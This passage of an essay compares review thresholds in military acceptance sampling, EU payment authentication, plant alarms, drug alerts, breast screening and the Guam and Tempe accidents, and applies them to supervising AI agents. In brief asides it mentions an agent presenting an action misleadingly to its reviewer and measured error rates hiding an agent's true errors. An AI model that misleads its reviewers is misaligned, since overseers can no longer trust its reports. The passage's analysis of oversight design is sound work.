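Every supplier started on normal inspection. If inspectors rejected two of five consecutive lots, they switched to tightened inspection, which usually kept the sample size the same but allowed fewer defects. They returned to normal inspection after accepting five consecutive lots. If tightened inspection lasted for ten consecutive lots, the buyer was supposed to stop accepting lots by sample until the supplier improved.

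Reduced inspection, which used much smaller samples, was harder to get. The last ten lots had to have passed normal inspection with few defects in their samples, production had to be steady, and the responsible authority had to agree. One rejected lot ended reduced inspection, as did irregular or delayed production.

Brown and Rutemiller calculated the long-run effect of these rules. The table shows their results for an acceptable quality level of 1% and a normal sample of 80 pieces.

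| Supplier's true defect rate | Pieces checked per lot, on average | Lots rejected | Lots before sampling stops, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 38 | 0.2% | 664,173 |
| 1% | 65 | 3.9% | 661 |
| 1.5% | 79 | 16.8% | 59 |
| 2% | 80 | 33.1% | 25 |

A supplier whose defect rate was exactly at the agreed level still had about one lot in 26 rejected. If it halved that rate, it had almost no lots rejected and inspectors checked far fewer pieces. If it doubled the rate, it had a third of its lots rejected and could expect the buyer to stop sampling after 25 lots. The rules therefore gave suppliers a reason to keep doing better than the contract required. *Preservation of the Military Standards for Acceptance Sampling* (Fortini, 2026) likewise describes smaller samples as a reward for a long run of accepted lots.

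### Why the military gave up acceptable defect levels

By the 1980s, the phrase "acceptable quality level" had become an embarrassment, according to *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices* (Richter and Lorber, 1994), a study for the Pentagon. A plan might accept a lot with three defects in the sample and reject one with four. This led suppliers to believe that the military would tolerate less than the contract required, and it gave Congress and the public the impression that the military would willingly pay for defective goods.

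Critics also considered the method out of date. The best manufacturers were by then counting defects in parts per million, far too few for a sample of 80 to detect. They reached those rates by controlling the production process instead of sorting its output. This objection is stronger than the first, because the switching rules penalised suppliers who treated the agreed level as good enough.

From 1986, a series of Pentagon memos told officials to remove acceptable defect levels from military specifications. Inspectors could still take samples, but could accept a lot only if its sample contained no defects. The memos gave little guidance on how to do this, and many contractors and government inspectors fell back on inspecting every piece. Richter and Lorber suggest that people feared the press would find out they had accepted a lot with defects in its sample. Like the banks that filed defensive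 reports, inspectors would take the blame for a missed error but didn't pay for the extra checks. Their study doesn't measure how common this was. Lorber had been a senior Army quality official and had written one of the 1989 memos.

Control over inspection was also moving to suppliers. The next edition of the standard, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), let contractors set the amount of inspection in their own written procedures and no longer required an official's consent for reduced inspection. In return, the government no longer promised to accept a lot that passed the contractor's sampling.

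The military cancelled the standard in February 1995, mainly as part of a wider reform. In the Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), a memo to the armed services, Defense Secretary William Perry made military standards a last resort that needed a waiver. He wanted access to commercial technology and lower costs, and told the services to replace much of their own inspection with suppliers' process controls and civilian standards. The military was also cutting staff at the time, as Bell (1998) of Boeing points out, and having fewer inspectors would have given it another reason to let suppliers check themselves.

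The cancellation notice, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-105E (Notice 1)* (1995), didn't abolish acceptable defect levels. It referred buyers to a civilian standard with the same basic sampling tables, as Fortini confirms. The larger change came in April 1996 with MIL-STD-1916, the department's *DoD Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* (1996). Its stated aim was to stop suppliers from treating acceptable quality levels as "contractually sufficient goals".

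Under this standard, a supplier can propose its own way of showing that its goods are sound, usually through process controls. If the government approves, the supplier can reduce or stop sampling. The supplier's quality system remains open to on-site review, and the Department of Defense can withdraw approval if the new method gives less assurance than the original inspection or the process doesn't stay stable.

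Under an early draft, a supplier would have earned this freedom through its capability index, which is the distance between a process's average and the nearest tolerance limit, divided by three standard deviations. For a critical feature, the supplier would inspect every piece at an index of 1.33, take samples at 1.66 and stop sampling at 2.00.

Suppliers without an approved method have to use tables that allow no defects in the sample. Richter and Lorber, who helped draft the standard, say the tables deliberately carry a fairly high producer's risk, which is the chance of rejecting a good lot. Good suppliers can escape this risk by proving that their process works, while marginal ones pay for more screening. False rejections can motivate a supplier to improve because the supplier pays for them, but they don't put that pressure on a vendor whose customers do the reviewing.

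A lot can still contain defects even if the sample has none. Quality Digest's *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans* defends the change but concedes that it doesn't alter the statistics, arguing that its value lies in shifting attention to prevention.

### Which online payments can skip the check

When someone pays online in Europe, the payment firm normally has to carry out strong customer authentication. The payer proves their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). The payer sees the amount and the recipient, and the authentication produces a code that works only for that payment. This check is an escalation to the customer. The escalation is false whenever the payer is honest, and some honest payers give up on the payment.

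The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a payment firm skip the check on low-risk payments if the firm has kept fraud low. The Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets the limits, which require a lower fraud rate for larger payments.

| Payments up to | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
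| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of that type over the last 90 days, including payments that went through the full check. Suppose a firm handles €100 million of online card payments in that time. With €50,000 of fraud, it can skip the check on payments up to €250. With €70,000, the limit drops to €100, and with more than €130,000, the firm can't skip the check on any payment.

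Even with a low fraud rate, a firm has to score each payment for risk as it happens, and can't skip the check if it sees signs of trouble such as unusual spending, malware or an odd location. The European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, confirmed that a firm wanting to use the exemption on 14 September 2019, the day the rules took effect, needed a low enough fraud rate by then.

A firm can also lose the exemption. If its fraud rate goes over a limit, it must report this to its national regulator, and after two quarters in a row over the limit, it must stop skipping the check for payments in that range. It can start skipping the check again after one quarter within the limit. Because firms calculate their own fraud rates, an auditor must examine the method and the figures every year. The auditor must come from outside the firm in the first year and at least every three years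 after that.

Online payments of up to €30 are exempt from the check whatever the firm's record, but the exemption runs out after a total of €100 or after five payments, depending on which the firm counts. By contrast, a standing permission for a coding agent can last indefinitely. A customer can also put a recipient on a trusted list, but has to pass the full check to do so.

### Who pays when a skipped check lets fraud through

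Article 74 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive sets the liability rule. If the cardholder's bank doesn't require strong authentication, the cardholder bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently. If the shop or its payment firm doesn't accept strong authentication, it has to compensate the cardholder's bank. Payment firms usually pass such losses on to the shop by contract.

The rule puts both costs on the side that gains from skipping the check. Suppose a shop sells a €200 coat that cost it €180, and 5% of honest customers give up when they have to authenticate. Each check costs the shop about €1 in lost profit. If the shop skips the check and the buyer is a thief, it loses the €180 coat. The shop therefore gains by skipping the check when the chance of fraud is below about 0.55%. If the bank had to cover the fraud, the shop would want to skip every check.

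The legal limit applies to a firm's whole business, so it constrains this choice only when too many payments turn out to be fraudulent. The limit and the liability rule also cover different firms. According to the European Banking Authority, when a shop's payment firm wants to skip the check, only that firm's own fraud rate matters, since one firm can't be expected to know another's. That rate combines all the shops the firm serves, so a careful shop can lose the exemption because of fraud at other shops, while a careless one can keep it if the others have little fraud.

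The *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023. This was about 0.002% of the value of all payments, a stable share. Cards accounted for €1.3 billion and credit transfers for €2.5 billion, according to A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*.

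Fraud is a larger share of card payments. It made up 0.031% of their value in the first half of 2023, according to an earlier edition of the report, summarised in riskcompliance.biz's *ECB and EBA publish joint report on payment fraud*. A firm with that rate could exempt payments up to €250. But the figure includes payments in shops, where fraud is generally rarer, so the online rate was probably higher.

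The earlier edition also found less fraud among payments with strong authentication than among those without it, especially for cards. A&O Shearman, a law firm, suggests that fraudsters may be exploiting the exemptions, because fraudulent card payments far outnumber other kinds. But they could also outnumber other kinds because people make a great many card payments.

The two authorities conclude that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed to prevent. But fraudsters increasingly trick account holders into making the payment themselves. The victim passes the check, so the rule about skipped checks doesn't shift the loss to anyone else.

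This probably helps to explain who pays for payment fraud in Ireland. Fraudulent payments there rose by more than a quarter to about €180 million in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026). EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026) reports that customers bore €84 million of the €112.7 million in losses recorded by providers based in Ireland. An agent's reviewer can similarly be blamed for approving an action that the agent presented misleadingly.

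### The cost of refusing honest customers

The official fraud rate does not count the opposite error, in which a bank wrongly declines an honest payment. A firm could therefore meet every limit in the table by refusing many honest customers.

A wrongly declined payment mainly hurts the shop and the customer. If a bank wrongly declines payment for a €200 coat and the customer doesn't try again, the shop loses €20 of profit. The bank loses only its fee from the sale, which EU law caps at 0.3% for consumer credit cards, or 60 cents here. If the bank would have to cover any fraud, it prefers to decline the payment once the chance of fraud passes about 0.3%. At that level of risk, it refuses some 330 honest customers for each thief. A shop that had to cover the fraud would accept the payment up to a 10% chance of fraud.

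If the shop's side skips the check, it takes on the liability, so the bank has less reason to refuse the payment. But the bank can still decline it, and doesn't have to compensate the shop for the lost sale. Even in this carefully regulated system, the rules cover how to measure missed errors and who pays for them, but leave false alarms to the market. Banks have some reason to avoid false alarms, because customers whose cards are declined too often may switch to another bank.

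### Who would count an agent's errors

Military procurement and card payment rules both allow lighter checks after a good record and return to stricter ones if the record worsens. A shop could adapt the card rule for its refund agent, for example by letting it pay refunds of up to $100 without review as long as wrong refunds stay below 0.13% of the total value.

The difficulty is measuring that 0.13%. A military inspector compares a part with its specification. A cardholder who sees an unfamiliar payment on a statement can report it and get the money back. But a customer has no reason to complain about a refund that is too large.

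Suppose the shop pays $1 million in refunds in a quarter and $5,000 of that is wrong, but it finds only $1,000 of the errors. The measured error rate is 0.1%, so the agent keeps its exemption even though the true rate, 0.5%, is almost four times the limit. Anyone who wants to keep the agent running without review has a reason not to look for the other $4,000. Payment firms have the same incentive, but their fraud figures start with complaints from victims, and auditors check those figures.

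Without such complaints, an independent checker would have to review a random sample of the refunds that the agent paid without asking. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.13% are wrong, the checker would have to review about 2,300 refunds and find no errors, which would cost $9,200 at $4 per check. A vendor could pool the results from many customers, much as a payment firm's fraud rate covers all its shops, but the pooled rate could hide a high error rate at any one customer.

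The record also has to be that of the agent now in use. Military suppliers went back to normal inspection when production became irregular, even if no lot had failed. The equivalent for an agent would be to restore full review whenever the vendor changes the model or the shop changes its returns policy. Otherwise a new model would be exempt from full review because of its predecessor's record.

Fraud can also be hard to count. In the European Banking Authority's *Criteria for the application of the transaction risk analysis (TRA) exemption*, someone asks whether a firm's fraud rate should include "friendly" fraud, in which customers dispute payments they did make. In *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found*, Adams (2026) reports that the payment processor Adyen believes falling totals hide a move towards such harder-to-spot forms.

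What counts as an agent's error is more open to dispute. If the agent refunds a loyal customer two days after the returns deadline, the head of customer service and the finance department may disagree about whether that was good judgement or a mistake. Military buyers limited such arguments by classifying possible defects as critical, major or minor before inspection began. The shop and its vendor would need a similar list of possible errors before either could say whether the agent's record justified lighter review.

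## Vendor defaults and local correction: plant alarms, drug alerts and breast screening

Process plants, hospitals and breast-screening programmes have decades of experience with warnings that come too often. Plant control software sounds an alarm so that an operator will step in. Prescribing software interrupts a doctor who orders a risky combination of drugs. In breast screening, a radiologist who sees something suspicious on an X-ray recalls the woman for more tests. In plants and hospitals, suppliers set the software to warn readily, and local staff later tried to cut the warnings back. Breast screening can be compared across two countries whose radiologists do the same job under different rules.

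### Alarms that cost nothing to add

Until the 1970s, operators ran plants from large panels. Every alarm took up panel space and engineers' time, so somebody had to justify each one, according to *Alarm Management* (2021), a presentation by the control-system maker ABB. A hard-wired alarm could cost $1,000, and a unit typically had no more than 30 to 50, according to Siemens' *Preventing Unplanned Downtime through Alarm Management*.

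Plant-wide software called a distributed control system then replaced the panels, and adding an alarm took a few clicks. The supplier Yokogawa acknowledges in *Effective Alarm Management Planning Using ANSI/ISA-18.2* that some building blocks of this software could generate tens of alarms by default. Users had to disable the ones they didn't want. According to Octave's *Taming the wild alarm system*, many engineers assumed the manufacturer had a good reason for offering a "high", a "high-high" and a third, still higher alarm on one measurement, so they used all three.

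The suppliers were only one cause. In Chemical Processing's *Distributed Control Systems* (2005), the alarm consultant Ian Nimmo says control engineers added alarms because they could, and safety teams added more to make up for weaknesses in a plant's design. Operators also asked for alarms, because a 15-inch screen had replaced the panel that showed them the whole process. A plant could go from 150 alarms to 14,000. Even the first Honeywell system came with sensible advice on choosing alarms, but nobody followed it.

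In terms of the earlier formula, each warning placed almost no burden on whoever added the alarm (a), but they could still be blamed for a missing one (b). The warnings took up the operators' attention, and could keep doing so for the 20 years or more that a plant runs, as Rockwell Automation points out.

### Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. About five hours later, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Nobody died, but 26 people had minor injuries and repairs cost about £48 million.

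Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's safety regulator, counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. The two operators on duty had to recognise and act on one every 2.4 seconds. Sorting the alarms by priority couldn't help them, because the system classed 87% of its alarms as high priority.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several causes besides the alarms, including poor maintenance, a change to the plant that nobody had assessed for safety, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Still, the accident persuaded the industry that a plant can have too many warnings. In 1999 the plant engineers' association EEMUA published a guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, whose fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). A US standard, ISA-18.2,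 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, cover much of the same material.

### A limit on the operator's workload

EEMUA 191 bases its benchmarks on how many alarms one person can handle. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) summarises these benchmarks.

| Situation | Alarms per operator | Rating |
|---|---|---|
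| Normal running | Fewer than 1 in 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| Normal running | 1 in 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Normal running | More than 1 a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| After an upset | Under 10 in 10 minutes | Should be manageable |
| After an upset | 20 to 100 in 10 minutes | Hard to cope with |
| After an upset | Over 100 in 10 minutes | Operator likely to abandon the system |

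The guide also recommends that operators spend no more than a third of their time on alarms. The cost formula uses a fixed price per review and has no such limit. At Milford Haven, the alarm rate was about 25 times the manageable level.

To get below these limits, a plant carries out a review called rationalisation, in which a team asks what each alarm protects against, what the operator should do, how long the operator has and what happens if nobody responds. If the operator has nothing to do, the team will usually remove the alarm or downgrade it to an alert, a notice that can wait. The answers also help the team set the threshold that triggers the alarm. The threshold has to be far enough from normal running that the alarm doesn't sound every day, but the alarm must still sound early enough for the operator to respond, which is one of the principles in HSE's *Why is alarm management an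 issue?*.

exida's *Who should participate in alarm rationalization?* recommends a team of four or five: a senior operator, a process engineer, a production engineer, a control system engineer and a facilitator with no stake in the unit under review. exida, a consultancy that supplies such facilitators, considers the operator essential and brings in safety engineers as needed. The Energy Institute makes a safety specialist one of the core members.

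One company consulted by the Energy Institute removed or downgraded a number of alarms on the advice of experienced operators. A later risk assessment found that the plant's safety case relied on several of them, and the company had to restore them. The operators knew which alarms were a nuisance in daily work, but an alarm for a rare disaster can look like one for years, so a safety specialist's judgment matters too.

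Operators can also keep too many alarms. Nimmo describes some who refused to give up any, even though the flood of alarms hampered them in every disturbance. Reviews by the supplier alone can also fail. In another of Nimmo's cases, a plant hired the manufacturer of its control system to fix the alarms and gave it outdated drawings. The manufacturer spent its budget on alarms for equipment that was no longer in service, a mistake that any of the plant's operators would have noticed.

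### Results at three plants

| Plant | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian gas plant (ABB) | 400 alarms per 10 minutes | 8 per 10 minutes |
| Kuwaiti refinery, one subsystem (Al-Mutairi and colleagues) | Over 450 an hour per operator | Alarm counts more than 30 times lower |
| Irving Oil refinery, two units (Automation World) | Rate not published | Daily alarms down 45% |

Al-Mutairi, Isac and colleagues, engineers at Kuwait's national refining company, describe a new complex with 200,000 alarm points. If the 30-fold fall in alarms applied evenly, each operator in the subsystem went from seven or eight alarms a minute to about one every four minutes, close to the "manageable" level. Automation World's *35 Percent Reduction in Alarms at an Oil Refinery* reports that the review at Irving Oil removed 35% of configured alarms.

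All three accounts come from companies that carried out a review or from the trade press, and plants whose reviews failed have less reason to publish. Fewer alarms don't prove that operators catch more problems, since a plant could halve its alarm rate by deleting alarms it needs. The best evidence on this point comes from the Egyptian plant, where shutdowns fell from 25 a year to 6. ABB values that reduction at about $2 million a year in extra production.

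Reviews can also miss the most important alarms, which the Energy Institute warns are usually the ones that sound least often. In Nimmo's example, two engineers sensibly started with the 12 alarms that produced 53% of all activations. But a plant that reviews only its most frequent alarms may never check whether the alarm for a runaway reaction gives operators time to respond.

### Drug alerts that doctors override

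Hospital prescribing software checks orders against a list of dangerous drug combinations, which the hospital usually buys from a specialist supplier. When a doctor orders a combination on the list, an alert appears, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert, often after giving a reason.

*Clinical Decision Support Systems Could Be Modified To Reduce "Alert Fatigue" While Still Minimizing The Risk Of Litigation* (Kesselheim, Cresswell and colleagues, 2011) argues that these lists are long partly because suppliers fear lawsuits over a missing warning. The supplier is in much the same position as the vendor that is liable for errors and pays nothing for reviews. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much shorter the lists would be without the legal risk.

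*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. The ranges are wide because the studies covered different kinds of alert, from allergies to doses for elderly patients.

An overridden alert can still be useful. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) studied a Saudi hospital where doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. The two most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended. If they did so, the alert changed their care even though the records count it as overridden, but it had no such effect if they only picked the first reason on the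 menu to close the window.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* shows the effect of a shorter alert list in primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, and doctors accepted 40% of the 24,849 that remained. Reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of overrides appropriate. At those rates, doctors accepted 40 of every 100 alerts, rightly overrode 41 and wrongly overrode 19. If all the accepted alerts were justified, 59 in 100 pointed to a real problem, and doctors acted on about two thirds of those. They probably acted on a larger share, because the sample came from the 62 doctors who overrode alerts most often.

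Inappropriate overrides of drug alerts can harm patients. In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) examined 2,448 overrides and judged 81.6% appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The inappropriate overrides, fewer than a fifth of the total, therefore accounted for more than half of the events.

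### Removing or downgrading alerts

*Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two US teaching hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One hospital showed every alert in the same way. The other sorted them into three levels, so that the mildest didn't interrupt the doctor and the most severe couldn't be overridden. Doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the second hospital and 10% at the first. For the most severe alerts the figures were 100% and 34%, but the 100% only reflects the block on overriding. The moderate alerts allow a fairer comparison because doctors at both hospitals could override them, and compliance with those was also 29% and 10%. Other differences between the hospitals could explain some of the gap.

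A later trial in nine Dutch intensive care units gives stronger evidence (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024, *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care on the administration of high-risk drug combinations, and their monitoring*). Intensive care patients are already under constant observation, so staff learn nothing new from many standard warnings. The researchers switched off the alerts that specialists considered low-risk in that setting, at a randomly assigned time for each unit. Patients then received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations.

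In this trial, staff made fewer serious errors after the software stopped warning them about minor ones. The experiments with people supervising agents couldn't establish such an effect. However, the trial counted dangerous drug combinations rather than injured patients. The specialists were also judging drug pairs with well-known effects, while the effects of an agent's riskiest actions may be less well known.

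Stricter alerts can do harm too. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to see or not see a near-total block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. Their *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* reports that clinicians who met the block gave up the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the other group. But four patients had to wait for a drug they needed, a harm that counting only prevented combinations would have missed, and the researchers ended the trial early.

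Even the people who do the work find it hard to decide which alerts to turn off. For *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (2008), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues asked 24 doctors and pharmacists at a Dutch hospital about its most frequently overridden alerts. The respondents disagreed about which ones could safely be turned off for the whole hospital. A cardiologist may find a warning about a heart drug pointless when a surgeon at the same hospital needs it. The Dutch trial avoided this problem by changing alerts for only one kind of ward.

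Weingart, Simchowitz and colleagues (2009) estimated the benefits of drug alerts in *An Empirical Model to Estimate the Potential Impact of Medication Safety Alerts on Patient Safety, Health Care Utilization, and Cost in Ambulatory Care*. An expert panel judged that it took 331 alerts to prevent one adverse drug event, which saved about $1,000 in medical care. A tenth of the alerts accounted for 60% of the prevented events and 78% of the savings. Alerts in that tenth therefore saved about $24 each on average, and the rest about 74 cents each.

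If an alert takes up a dollar's worth of a doctor's time, a hospital that counts only medical bills should switch off all but a tenth of its alerts. Its patients would then suffer the 40% of events that those alerts had been preventing. Medical bills don't include the patient's pain and lost work, so a hospital that sets its alerts by its own budget will switch off too many.

### Twice as many recalls

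In breast screening, radiologists set the threshold by their own judgement. Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues (2003) compared 5.5 million mammograms from 1996 to 1999 in *Comparison of Screening Mammography in the United States and the United Kingdom*. The US figures came from a research network of clinics and a government programme for women on low incomes. The table covers women aged 50 to 54 at their first screening.

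| | US research network | US government programme | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 14.4% | 12.5% | 7.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Recalls per cancer found | 25 | 21 | 12 |

US radiologists recalled nearly twice as many women but did not find more cancers. Women in the US also had about twice as many surgical biopsies with benign results.

Over ten years, the comparison is less favourable to the UK. Of 1,000 women in their fifties, the US research network would recall 477 and find 24.5 cancers, while the UK would recall 175 and find 19.4. Much of this difference arises because the UK invites women every three years, while US women typically went every year or two. The US network would make about 59 more recalls for each additional cancer found. Some women would accept that trade-off, so the ten-year figures don't show that the US approach is wrong. The first-screening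 figures are better evidence about the radiologists' recall threshold, because they compare one reading with one reading.

### Lawsuits, practice and targets

Fear of lawsuits is the usual explanation for the higher US recall rate. A US radiologist who misses a cancer risks being sued, while a woman recalled unnecessarily rarely has a claim. In the UK, the health service covers negligence claims against its staff. The formula therefore predicts that US radiologists will need to be more confident that a mammogram is clear before passing it, and so will recall more women.

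Elmore, Taplin and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Does Litigation Influence Medical Practice?* by comparing 124 US radiologists' survey answers with their recall rates. About half had faced a malpractice claim of some kind, and more than half said that worry about lawsuits had increased how often they recommended a biopsy. Yet the radiologists who had been sued, or who worried most, did not recall more women than the others. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because comparing US radiologists with each other can't reveal the effect if nearly all of them practise defensively.

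The cancer figures suggest another cause, which is that British radiologists could tell suspicious images from harmless ones more accurately. If the Americans had been equally skilled and simply more cautious, their additional recalls should have turned up additional cancers, but they turned up hardly any. *Improving the Accuracy of Mammography* (Esserman, Cowley and colleagues, 2002) found a similar gap in accuracy when radiologists from both countries read the same test films. At the same rate of false alarms, the British radiologists found 79% of the cancers, compared with 76% for the US radiologists who read the most films and 65% for those who read the fewest.

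Practice probably accounts for much of this. The UK programme expects its readers to interpret at least 5,000 screening mammograms a year, while US rules require 960 over two years. Two people also normally read each image in the UK. Better judgement reduces both kinds of error, as the warehouse's scanning records did for the shop.

The UK programme also sets targets for both false alarms and missed cancers. Clinics should recall fewer than 10% of women at a first screening and fewer than 7% at later ones, and they have to find a minimum number of cancers. A clinic that ignored suspicious images to meet the recall target would risk failing the detection target. US clinics must follow up their positive results, but federal rules set no limit on recalls. UK readers have second opinions and targets as well as more practice, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes.

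The gap has lasted through the change from film to digital images. Lehman, Arao and colleagues (2017), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography*, report that US radiologists recalled 11.6% of women and found 5.1 cancers per 1,000. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection*, report a recall rate of about 4.2% and 8.8 cancers per 1,000 in a trial with 1.2 million women in England. The cancer figures aren't directly comparable, because women in England are screened every three years, which leaves more cancers to find each time. To test the effect of fatigue, the trial had the two readers go through each batch in opposite orders so that they would tire on different images, but this didn't help them find more cancers.

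### The work behind a local threshold

Local correction clearly reduced false warnings in plants. In the Dutch hospitals it also reduced serious errors, which is a better and rarer result. Both corrections took far more work than changing a setting.

According to Nimmo, an experienced team can usually review about 30 alarms a day, so a plant with 14,000 needs nearly two working years. One team reviewed only five a day because its members had other duties, and expected to take more than three years. The Kuwaiti engineers first had to build a single database with 30 to 35 details about each alarm, because contractors had delivered their lists in different formats and the settings in the control system didn't always match them. A company with an agent may have only a few dozen escalation rules, which a team could review in a day or two, but as with the alarms, the team will have to work out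 why each rule exists if nobody wrote it down.

Once a plant has set its alarm limits, it doesn't let each shift adjust them. Under EEMUA 191, operators may set their own alerts, but they shouldn't be able to change the limit that triggers an alarm. Changes go through a formal procedure that records the reason and checks the consequences, and the target for unauthorised changes is zero. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) attributes differences in settings between operators to the lack of such a procedure. Irving Oil uses software that enforces the approved settings every day. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" in a coding agent is making the kind of change that these plants try to prevent.

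Regulators mostly let plants set their own alarm limits and regulate how they maintain them. Federal rules in the eCFR require US pipeline operators to have a written alarm plan. At least once a month, operators must identify safety-related points where false alarms have occurred or where someone has suppressed an alarm, which could cause them to miss a real problem. They must also verify the limits on safety-related alarms at least once a year and whenever they calibrate or change the instruments.

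## Accident and failure reports: who set the threshold and who paid

US pipeline operators must check for suppressed alarms every month. On Guam in the 1990s, US air traffic control left an alarm suppressed for two and a half years, and an airliner crashed in the area the alarm no longer covered.

### Guam: a warning limited to a one-mile ring

The alarm was a minimum safe altitude warning. Software compares the height of each aircraft on the radar with a safe height for that spot, and alerts a controller if the aircraft is too low or soon will be. The controller then has someone warn the crew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, installed the system at Guam in 1990 to cover the area within 55 nautical miles of the radar.

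In March 1993, FAA staff prepared new settings that blocked every alert within 54 miles. *GUAM ARTS-11A MSAW CHRONOLOGY* (1997), an exhibit from the accident investigation, describes the change as intentional, meant to eliminate "numerous nuisance low altitude alerts". Alerts then worked only in a one-mile-wide ring far from the runway, less than 4% of the original area. According to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, the radar centre on Guam asked for the change and the FAA's regional office approved it as a temporary measure.

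The settings took effect in February 1995. FAA inspectors noticed the block that July but recorded it only as information, so nobody had to act on it. New software in April 1996 kept the block, and the report on another inspection a year later didn't mention it.

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 approached Guam at night in rain. The captain descended too early and the aircraft hit a hill short of the runway, killing 229 of the 254 people on board. An alert to the controller had been blocked. Without the block, the controller would have received it about 64 seconds before impact, according to the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022). Investigators judged this long enough for a warning to reach the crew and for the crew to climb. A second radar system at the centre displayed an alert, but only about six seconds before the crash.

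The 64 seconds would have saved the aircraft only if the controller had responded. After the accident, the FAA adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts and restored full coverage within 17 days. Controllers then heard about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, they would have heard about 16,000 between February 1995 and the crash. The experiments on false alarms suggest that people used to so many might react slowly to a real one. The quick repair shows that the FAA had a better option in 1993 than blocking nearly all alerts.

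The block made controllers' shifts quieter at the risk of passengers who knew nothing about it. Who paid compensation is harder to trace. CaseyGerry, a law firm that represented some of the victims, lists the result only as a confidential settlement.

### Tempe: a car that waited one second

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel.

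Uber's engineers had been worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake hard or swerve for a danger that didn't exist, so they programmed it to wait one second before reacting to any emergency it detected. During that second, the car could check the danger and look for another path, or the driver could take over. Uber was relying on the driver to step in, but according to the NTSB, the car gave no signal that the second had begun.

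| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg and the car classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The car switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", discarding her earlier movements each time |
| 1.2 | The car determines that a collision is imminent and the one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | The wait ends, and the car sounds an alert and starts to slow gently |
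| 0.02 | The driver takes the steering wheel |

Uber's limits on how sharply the car could brake probably mattered more than the better-known one-second wait. If braking within those limits couldn't prevent a collision, the system slowed the car only gently. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once within the limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Braking as hard as the road's grip allowed could have slowed the car to under 20 mph or even stopped it.

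Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, because their radar might have interfered with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggest that with these systems on, the car might have avoided Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The cars had cameras pointing at the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

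Each of these choices left more to the driver, Rafaela Vasquez. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB found that she was streaming a television show on her phone, but her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, enough to prevent the crash.

The NTSB's summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of drivers, and its failure to deal with automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails.

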